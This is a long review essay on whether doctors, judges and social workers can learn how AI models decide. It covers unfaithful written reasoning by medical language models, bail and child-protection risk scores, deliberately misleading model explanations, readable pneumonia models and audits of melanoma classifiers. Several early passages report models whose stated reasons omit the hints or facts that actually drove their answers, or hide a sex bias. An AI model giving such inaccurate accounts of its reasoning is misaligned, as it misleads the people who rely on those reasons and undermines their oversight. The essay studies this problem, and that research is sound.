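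The 72.9 percent figure also overstates how often the reasons were false. If changing a patient's age has no effect on the answer, a faithful explanation can leave her age out. The figure counts these harmless omissions together with failures like the mountain sickness answer. In the same study, corrupting the written steps barely changed the models' accuracy, and asking for an answer without any steps did not reduce it. These two results are stronger evidence that the steps contributed little.

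In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared the facts that influenced a model's answers with the facts its explanations cited. They removed one fact at a time from 30 medical exam questions and measured how much each model's answers changed over 50 attempts. They then calculated how closely each fact's influence matched how often the explanations cited it, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of error.

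One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. She was alert on arrival at hospital but refused food and fluids and insisted that she was fat. Removing her mental state on arrival from the question changed Claude's answers more than removing any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less influence. A doctor who believed the explanations would misjudge which changes to the case affect Claude's answer.

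Other researchers removed only the facts or steps that the model had cited. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found that removing a cited medical concept changed the answer 23.3 percent of the time, across six models and 150 exam questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions and found that only about 10 percent of the reasoning steps changed the answer when removed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a figure below 2 percent on 486 medical questions.

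These figures probably understate how faithful written reasons are, because several findings often support a diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a cloudy X-ray would probably make the same diagnosis without knowing about the fever, but she can still honestly cite it. This may partly explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less often when the model was right (21.2 percent) than when it was wrong (39.8 percent). Questions with plenty of evidence are easier to answer, and losing one clue matters less. Bolla and colleagues instead suggest that the models may have used shortcuts and justified the answers afterwards.

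Removal tests can also make an explanation look more faithful than it is, because a model may change its answer for no medical reason. In one of Bolla's examples, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer about a newborn with a heart defect when the researchers only reworded the case.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes another possibility, called scaffolding, in which writing out steps makes a model much more accurate even though the steps are interchangeable. The radiologists' version of GPT-4 may have worked this way, since it was right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps. If so, the steps would have improved its accuracy without reliably explaining why it chose a diagnosis.

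Experiments with hints give clearer evidence that models' written reasons can be unfaithful. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question, sometimes pointing to a wrong option. Without hints, the models answered 86 to 92 percent of the questions correctly, but when a hint pointed to a wrong option, they chose it 74 to 85 percent of the time. The hint therefore caused most of those wrong answers. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it in about half the cases with wrong hints.

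A doctor who types her own suspicion into a question may be giving the model a similar hint. If the model agrees with her, its medical reasons may look like an independent opinion. The evidence is limited, however. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of such tests, notes that Afolabi's study was small and used only multiple-choice questions. Newer models may also behave differently.

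The same problem occurs outside medicine. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman in 70 percent. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never sex, so a hospital manager reading them would have seen no sign of the bias.

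### What a doctor can learn from a written reason

A good written reason can teach a doctor something about her patient. Suppose a radiologist is reading the scan of a man who has lost weight and vomits after meals. The model suggests superior mesenteric artery syndrome, in which an artery squeezes the first part of the bowel, and cites a narrowing where the artery crosses it. If she had overlooked the narrowing, she can now find it on the scan and check the diagnosis in a textbook. The finding is just as useful to her even if it did not influence the model's answer.

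She cannot be sure from the text that the narrowing influenced the answer. The model may have responded only to the weight loss and vomiting, in which case it might make the same diagnosis for a patient with those symptoms and a normal bowel. To find out, she would have to submit the case again with a scan that showed no narrowing, and repeat the test several times because the answers vary. She would also have to test the model on other patients' cases to learn whether the pattern was general.

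The radiologist in this example benefits from medical information, not from the information about the model that the argument from expert use requires.

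## What has happened in courts and child protection?

Researchers who test dermatologists can check every answer because biopsies have already shown which moles were melanomas. In bail and child protection, the decision can make the correct answer impossible to observe. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether he would have committed a crime if released, and social workers who take a child into care never learn what would have happened at home.

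### Outcomes that nobody sees

This is known as the selective labels problem (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). In an invented example, a program recommends jail for 30 of 100 defendants and release for the other 70. The judge overrides it 20 times, and police later arrest four of the ten people she released against its advice. She jailed the other ten against its advice, so no one can observe whether they would have been arrested if released.

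| Judge's override | People | Judge was right | Judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released despite advice to jail | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Jailed despite advice to release | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |

The judge was right in 16 of her 20 overrides (80 percent) if all ten people in the second row would have committed crimes, and in six (30 percent) if none of them would have. The court's records fit both possibilities. Released defendants with similar scores are a poor guide to what the ten she jailed would have done, because she may have jailed those ten for a reason missing from the program's data, such as a threat against a witness.

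Researchers can get round part of the problem by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the program's advice. Suppose she releases 80 of 100 defendants without the advice, and 20 of them commit crimes while 60 do not. With the advice, she releases 80 of another 100, and 16 commit crimes while 64 do not. Call the number in each hundred who would stay out of trouble if released N. Nobody knows N, but random selection makes it about the same in both groups. Her errors are the released people who commit crimes plus the jailed people who would not have:

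errors without advice = 20 + (N − 60) = N − 40

errors with advice = 16 + (N − 64) = N − 48

The advice prevents eight errors per hundred defendants, whatever N is. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this kind of cancellation to compare judges with and without a program's help. The method works only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It does not identify which individual decisions were wrong, so researchers still can't check whether the judge recognised a particular bad score.

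### A secret formula

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using criminal records and an interview. Its best-known court challenge came from Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats the formula as a trade secret. He could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, but not how the program used them to calculate a score.

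The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Writing for the court, Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, held that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. The court required every pre-sentence report containing a score to carry these warnings:

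- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs its factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked its accuracy in Wisconsin.
- Its makers designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

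A judge who reads these warnings learns that some scores may be wrong, but not which ones. If a minority defendant scores 8, the third warning gives her a reason to doubt the score, but she still can't tell whether it should have been 5 or 8.

The justices did not understand the program either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She also said the court had made a mistake by refusing to accept a brief from Northpointe. The two sides disagreed about how the program used a defendant's sex. Loomis argued that it counted as a risk factor, while the state said that COMPAS only compared men with men and women with women. The court approved the use of sex without settling the question, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate.

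The case is therefore a clear example of acceptance without understanding, although the score may have had little influence on the sentence. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That distinction is hard to enforce, because a judge can always list other reasons for a sentence and may not know how much the score affected her.

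### A formula that judges can read

Risk tools don't have to be secret. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use at bail hearings, has a public points table, so a judge can work out a score by hand. It uses nine factors covering the person's age and criminal history, and doesn't use race or sex. It separately scores the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a crime, or commit a violent crime. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail, or release on a signed promise to return. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), researchers who tested the PSA tried to improve its rules while keeping them highly transparent.

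Their randomised trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in some cases and not in others. Imai and colleagues first analysed the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed a slightly updated version of the same interim data, and the percentages below are calculated from the counts in that later analysis.

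| | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge followed the recommendation more often when she could see it, though she imposed cash bail about as often either way. Her error rate did not change. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the recommendations without a judge would have led to significantly more errors than the judge made about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have done neither.

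If the judge had used the readable formula to pick out bad recommendations, her accuracy should have improved. The trial found no sign of that, but it could have missed a small effect in either direction. Her agreement with the PSA rose by 5.6 points, about a fifth of the cases in which they would otherwise have disagreed. If the PSA's error rate had been ten points higher than hers, copying it in a random fifth of their disagreements would have raised her error rate by only two points. The trial also evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, a study of child protection.

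Nobody tested what the judge knew about the PSA. She may have understood perfectly how its points table produces a score, but that would not tell her when a score is wrong. Suppose a judge knows that a score adds points for missed court dates, and learns that a defendant missed two because he was in hospital. She has good reason to discount his score, but only because she knows about him as well as the formula. She may rarely learn such facts at a short hearing. The trial also did not compare the PSA with an equally accurate score whose formula was hidden, so it can't show whether seeing the formula made any difference.

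### Which judges gain by overriding a score

In a larger set of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 percent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled its recommendations. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*). The data came from one US city, starting in October 2016 (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*).

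These researchers also had to deal with outcomes that nobody sees. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their study as one of several that use the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Some judges release many more people than others, so the people released by lenient judges give some idea of what would have happened if strict judges had released similar people. This method depends on more assumptions than a randomised trial, but it can cover many judges.

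In Dane County, the judge did better than the recommendations, whereas most of Angelova's judges did worse when they departed from theirs. Both findings may be right, because the Dane County judge could be one of the skilled minority, and the recommendations there were harsh, so a judge could improve on them simply by releasing more people. A recommendation depends on how much risk local officials will tolerate as well as on how well the score predicts crime.

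The skilled minority are the judges most likely to understand a score, but their success alone doesn't prove that they do. A judge might outperform the algorithm because she knows which facts it ignores, or because she is good at judging people and would do equally well without knowing its formula. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the judges to predict scores for new defendants.

Judges' reliance on a program can also change when they have learned nothing new about it. In Albright's Kentucky study, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. McKay (2025), describing this research in *Who decides?*, stresses that decisions changed even though the predictions of risk did not. Albright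 suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases a defendant who then commits a crime can point out that she followed official advice.

Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal shortly afterwards. There was little change in how many defendants missed court or committed crimes. A brief improvement in the judges' understanding of the algorithm is very unlikely to explain why they followed its advice more often.

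### Misleading explanations of a bail model

The PSA's formula is simple enough to publish. A more complicated model needs a separate explanation, which may leave out what a judge would object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this on law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most wanted it to use past jail time and past failures to appear in court, and they objected most to race and sex.

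The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and sex and ignoring the two facts the students most wanted it to use. They also wrote three explanations, each a set of if-then rules that gave the same output as the model in at least 97 percent of test cases. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either one of the explanations or the model's real rules, and asked them whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

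| What the students saw | Match with the model's output | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, sex and the two preferred facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two preferred facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so one answer changed a percentage by about ten points, but the gap between the first and last rows is too wide to be due to chance. The students' written reasons also show that they were mainly looking for race and sex.

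An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe the model, because facts about people are often correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect. Suppose every defendant in the data from the north of a city is Black and every defendant from the south is white. In these data, a model that jails people for being Black would give the same outputs as a rule that jails people from the north. A student who had learned the false rule could predict every output in the data, but would be wrong about Black defendants from the south and white defendants from the north, whom the data don't include. So understanding a model requires predicting what it would do in altered cases as well as familiar ones.

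The students checked the rules for improper factors, as a good lawyer would, and most of those who saw the real rules rejected the model. A readable model can therefore help legal experts when they already know from the law what to look for. But a wrong prediction is harder to spot than a forbidden factor, because legal experts know from the law that race should not count, but they can't learn from it which defendants will miss court.

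The experiment's participants were students, not judges, and they decided no cases. The researchers also designed the explanations to mislead, so the results can't show how often ordinary explanations mislead by accident. In a small follow-up, six other students used software that let them explore several explanations of the model and ask how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. That is somewhat encouraging, but these students came from the group that had already named race as a concern, and someone who did not suspect a particular fault might never ask about it.

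### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

Child protection offers better evidence that professionals can catch a program's errors in real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a program has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will end up in care is 18 or more, a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

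Officials later discovered that a software fault had corrupted some of the scores. For example, database searches sometimes returned zero when a family had a long history with public services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the screeners saw and the decisions they made.

The screeners often resisted scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the families that the program flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval may partly explain this. Some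 of the wrongly flagged families may also have deserved an investigation, because a score counted as wrong if it differed from the model's proper output, whether or not it fit the family's real situation.

The screeners did pay attention to the program. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 percent of the families it would have flagged if it had worked properly, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. Families whose scores were too low also seem to have needed help. Among the families that social workers visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of those with underestimated scores and to 15 percent of the rest. But nobody visited the families that screeners turned away, so the outcomes of those decisions are unknown.

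Although the scores came with no explanation, the screeners protected many children from wrong ones, apparently without discovering that the software was miscounting. They could hear what the caller said and look up the correct records, and they had learned the job before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the factors behind each score might have exposed the fault, because a screener would have seen a zero where she knew there were several earlier reports. But they think it might also have hidden the fault if screeners had trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

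A randomised trial in Colorado by Grimon and Mills provides stronger evidence on whether such a score helps children. Teams of social workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 for only some of 4,681 reports. The researchers measured harm using hospital records, which covered children whether or not anyone had investigated their families. Children whose reports had scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

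The teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so they did not get this result by copying the program. Their meeting notes suggest that having the score freed them to discuss things it did not cover, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills think it helped that the workers knew the score was based on the family's past child welfare records. If so, the workers benefited from a simple but accurate idea of what information the program used and lacked. They could have got that idea from one sentence about its inputs, without an explanation of each score. However, the trial tested access to a score, not what workers understood about it.

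### Explanations for call screeners

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave child protection screeners in Colorado the explanations that those in Allegheny County lacked. Their model used 461 factors to predict whether a child would enter care within two years. When 19 screeners first tried the scores without explanations, they tended to ignore scores that conflicted with their own view, and one team said it wished it knew how the model had reached its score. The researchers then built software with several kinds of explanation, and 13 screeners began reviewing seven cases each with it, but not all finished.

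| What the software showed | Case reviews in which screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|
| Factors that raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% |
| Typical factors among past children with the same score | 20.5% |
| How the score would change if a fact changed | 16.4% |
| How important each factor was to the model overall | 0% |

The screeners preferred a SHAP list, which describes a single output. They found little use for the tool for asking "what if" questions, even though it would have taught them most about how the model behaves. Zytek and colleagues report that the screeners showed "almost no interest in learning about the model itself" through explanations. This is understandable, because they usually have five to ten minutes for a case. In interviews, screeners had said that the "what if" tool could be useful for supervision and that the overall ranking of factors could be useful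 for training, so their answers during casework may understate their interest in the model.

Their trust mostly came from other sources. The most common reason they gave for trusting a score, in ten of 41 answers, was that it agreed with their intuition. In another three answers, the reason was that the explanation agreed with their intuition. This is similar to the reasoning of the doctors who judged a model by whether it highlighted the part of the lung they would have looked at.

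One screener did learn something real about the model's behaviour. She noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had substantially lowered a child's risk score. Her knowledge of families made this seem odd, and she wrote that she could not imagine it was protective. The model may have learned a shortcut, perhaps because families with incomplete records have fewer recorded problems. But she would have needed to test other cases to learn whether missing dates always lowered the score. The researchers saw no sign that screeners used explanations to correct the model's logic.

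The study can't show whether the explanations improved decisions. The researchers attached artificial data to real descriptions of calls, so there were no true outcomes to compare with the screeners' choices. They also did not ask the screeners to predict the model's score for a new child.

### The shortage of experiments with practising professionals

Few experiments have tested explanations on working judges, probation officers or prosecutors. None of the studies of real judges described above compared a score alone with the same score and an explanation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment on parole decisions, but its participants were not experts and its explanations used simulated data about bias. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal justice and found that the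 scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They also found large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to a program's advice.

The method used in Dane County could help fill these gaps, since Ben-Michael and colleagues note that it can handle more than two conditions. A court could randomly give its judges no score, a score alone, or a score with an explanation. It would then learn whether explanations reduce errors, even though it would never know what the jailed defendants would have done. Researchers could more easily measure how well a judge understands the score, because they can calculate it for any defendant, real or invented, and compare it with the score she predicted.

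## Can specialists find out how a model decides?

Doctors, judges and child protection workers use models to handle their cases, and anything they learn about how the models work is a by-product. In a few studies, researchers have asked specialists to examine the model itself, with no case to handle. These specialists learned much more, but took far longer than a working doctor could spare.

### A pneumonia model made of curves

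In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A less accurate model produced readable rules, including a surprising one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked doctors about the rule. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. They consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so most patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, some into intensive care. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive treatment would have made them less likely to die than other patients.

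The rule described the past correctly but could have killed people if a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home. The team was sure the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same records. They could have tested this by adding asthma to a patient's record and running the network again, but only the rule had given them a reason to try asthma. They knew ways to repair that fault, but they abandoned the network because they couldn't tell what other faults it had, such as treating pregnancy as protective because pregnant women also receive extra care.

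Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets with a readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, each described by 46 facts such as age, temperature and whether they had asthma. The model has this form:

g(p) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, and g(p) is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The baseline β₀ is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10 percent. Each fⱼ is a curve for one fact, and the fitting procedure learns its shape from the data. A doctor finds the patient's age along the bottom of the age curve and reads off the height, which is how much being that age adds to or subtracts from the total. The last part of the formula covers ten pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer, each shown as a coloured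 grid.

For example, the age curve adds 0.35 for an 86-year-old, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else about the patient adds nothing, the total is at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which means at least a 30 percent risk of death. Without the fever it would be −1.85, or 14 percent. A doctor can therefore use the curves to answer "what if" questions about any patient, which she could not do with the factor list for a single output.

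The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The readable model scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight.

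### Why the asthma finding needed doctors

The new model had learned the asthma pattern too, and its asthma graph showed it. An engineer could remove the effect by flattening the graph to zero, or a doctor could redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had missed these patterns because its rule-learning program had not produced rules about them. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

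Without the graph, a doctor would have had no reason to think that the model treated asthma as protective. Caruana remarks that nobody needs medical training to question the asthma rule, but an engineer who saw that the graph looked odd would still have needed the doctors to know what to do about it. If the rule came from a data-entry mistake, the records need correcting. If asthma really is protective, the rule should stay in the model. If the rule came from the treatment that asthma patients received, the model is dangerous for deciding who needs treatment.

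Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting how many of its customers will survive pneumonia should count asthma as lowering the risk, because customers with asthma will keep receiving good care.

The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, as if no rate in that range were riskier than any other. The researchers checked the data and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range and 91 percent had a recorded rate of zero, which apparently meant "normal" or "not measured". The flat stretch reflected missing data, and only someone who knows that normal heart rates fall in that range would have found it suspicious.

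Other explanations of the curves are untested guesses. The risk jumps slightly at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance. It jumps again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or because the model is wrong there. The account of asthma is more convincing because doctors knew how hospitals treat such patients, but it also rests on their judgment. Researchers could check it by counting how many of the asthma patients went into intensive care. The graph shows how asthma affects the model's output, but not why asthma patients survived more often. Caruana and colleagues say that the model is not causal and that experts have to infer the causes.

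Larger models are also harder to read. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs and grids, which a doctor could study in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 terms. The paper showed the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients and did not try to examine the whole model. This is again a list of factors, although an exact one.

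### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should use readable models like the pneumonia model instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. She mainly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, but an imperfect one is wrong about some cases, and the user can't tell which. For example, an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong about one defendant or patient in ten.

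An imitation can also give nearly the same outputs as the original model while using different facts, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment. Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the secret risk score in the Loomis case. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, which COMPAS does use, possibly in a way that ProPublica's simple model could not reproduce. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations.

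She criticises heat maps for showing which part of a picture a network used but not how it used it. In one of her illustrations, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see that the map for an absurd label would look just as convincing.

Rudin also gives practical reasons. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. With a readable formula, she could see that this factor is missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1 percent chance of containing a typing error, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicts reoffending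 as well as COMPAS does.

The main reply is that readable models are sometimes less accurate, and that their extra mistakes harm patients and defendants. Rudin calls the general belief in this trade-off a myth. She says that for data consisting of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complicated models usually perform about equally well. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 percent, and the team gained more by reading its models and correcting the data. The pneumonia results support her. But Caruana and colleagues begin their paper by saying that designers often have to choose between accuracy and readability. In another of the 1990s pneumonia datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

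The reply is strongest for images. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one of them. Rudin accepts that complex networks do much better on images, but she believes that designers can make them partly readable. One way is to use a simple rule to combine named features, as in the melanoma model that Chanda and colleagues tested in 2024. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, had not seen this design in clinical use. The design also leaves the network that detects the features unreadable.

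Rudin's argument about imitations doesn't show that specialists can't find out how a model decides. As in Páez's comparison with a subway map, an inaccurate imitation is still useful to people who know where it fails. The argument also doesn't apply when a specialist alters an input and runs the original model on it, because the new output comes from the model itself. With enough altered inputs, a specialist can study a model even if nobody can read it.

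### Making a mole look more dangerous

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined how five programs judge whether a mole is a melanoma. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the programs, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are smartphone apps. DeepDerm is a copy of a famous academic model that its makers said performed as well as a dermatologist. ModelDerm is an academic model, and European regulators approved a later version. The researchers built the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, to resemble the winner of a 2020 competition. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a set of photographs that no developer could have used for training.

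For each program, the researchers trained a generator, a second network that alters photographs. It receives a photograph and a target for the program's output, which runs from 0 for benign to 1 for malignant. It returns a new version of the photograph. At first the new versions are useless, but training gradually adjusts the generator to meet three requirements:

- The skin-cancer program's output for the new version must be close to the target.
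- The new version must look real to a third network, which is learning to tell altered photographs from genuine ones.
- If the generator then receives the new version with the original output as its target, it must return something close to the original photograph. This keeps it from replacing the mole with a different one.

The skin-cancer program stays the same throughout. Because the first requirement uses the program's actual output, the generator learns which changes raise or lower that output.

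The second requirement can cause an error, which DeGrave and colleagues found in an earlier version of the method. In that version, the third network compared altered photographs with genuine ones that had received the same output. Suppose many photographs that a program classifies as malignant include a ruler, but rulers don't affect its output. The generator would learn to add rulers because they make its pictures resemble genuine photographs classified as malignant. A dermatologist would then wrongly conclude that the program relied on rulers. To avoid this, DeGrave and colleagues had the third network compare altered photographs with genuine photographs of every kind.

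They also relaxed the third requirement until people could see the changes. The altered photographs therefore show which changes affect the output, but not the smallest change that would reverse a diagnosis.

For each of the five programs, the researchers trained one generator for ordinary photographs and one for dermoscopic photographs, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train. The generators made two versions of every photograph, one that the program classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other instead of with the original, so any quirk the generator added to both would cancel out.

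### Two dermatologists and 960 pairs

The researchers studied a pair only if the program called one version benign and the other malignant. Two dermatologists also rejected any picture with visible flaws. To compare the programs fairly, the researchers kept a photograph only if its pairs passed both checks for all five programs. This left 92 ordinary photographs and 100 magnified ones, or 960 pairs in total.

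The same two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which program a pair came from or which version the program had called malignant. For each pair, they first said which version looked more like a melanoma, then described every difference they could see, initially in their own words. After each had described 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a standard list, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" counted as the same feature. The dermatologists could still add new features later.

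Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial saw only three biased cases each and had to diagnose the patients at the same time.

For each program, the researchers counted how often the dermatologists had noted each feature and in which version it was stronger. They classed a feature as pushing the output towards benign or malignant only if it was stronger in that version more than twice as often as in the other. For example, if hair was more visible in the benign version of 30 pairs and the malignant version of ten, it would be classed as pushing the output towards benign. A split of 30 to 20 would be classed as having no clear direction.

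| Feature | Effect on the programs' outputs | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on magnified photographs | Yes |
| More colours in the mole | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Differed between programs | Not in melanoma guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in magnified photographs, sometimes more malignant in ordinary ones | No |
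| More textured surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Pinker image | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | No |

A darker mole was the most common difference for every program, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. Some programs also responded to irregular pigment networks or to a blue-white veil over the mole, both of which dermatologists associate with melanoma. The programs had therefore learned some of the signs that dermatologists use. Their responses to the surrounding skin varied much more from program to program.

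The findings helped explain particular mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless mole as malignant, partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the research team said they would have sent the patient for a biopsy for the same reason. In another false alarm, Scanoma's output depended partly on the smoothness of the surrounding skin, which a dermatologist would have had no reason to suspect.

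ModelDerm shows why medical knowledge alone is not enough to predict a program's output. On magnified photographs, a kind it had never trained on, it tended to rate darker moles as more benign. The dermatologists agreed with it less often than chance about which version of an image looked malignant, so a dermatologist who predicted its output from her own diagnosis would have done worse than by guessing. She would have had a better chance with the list of features, although nobody tested this.

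It is harder to say why the programs learned the doubtful features. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior researchers, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a program may have trained on many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. That could explain why hair sometimes pushed the output towards malignant in ordinary photographs. But hair usually pushed it towards benign in magnified photographs, which would require the opposite coincidence in the training data. The researchers could not check the apps' training data because the developers have not published how they trained the apps.

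### Recolouring 20,260 photographs

The list of features depends on a network that altered the photographs and on two people who interpreted the changes, and either could have been wrong. The most direct check is to change one feature, leave everything else alone and run the program again. DeGrave reports that researchers had done this with another skin-cancer program, which European regulators had approved. They marked patients' skin with gentian violet, an ink that surgeons use, compared the program's outputs before and after, and found that it relied partly on the ink.

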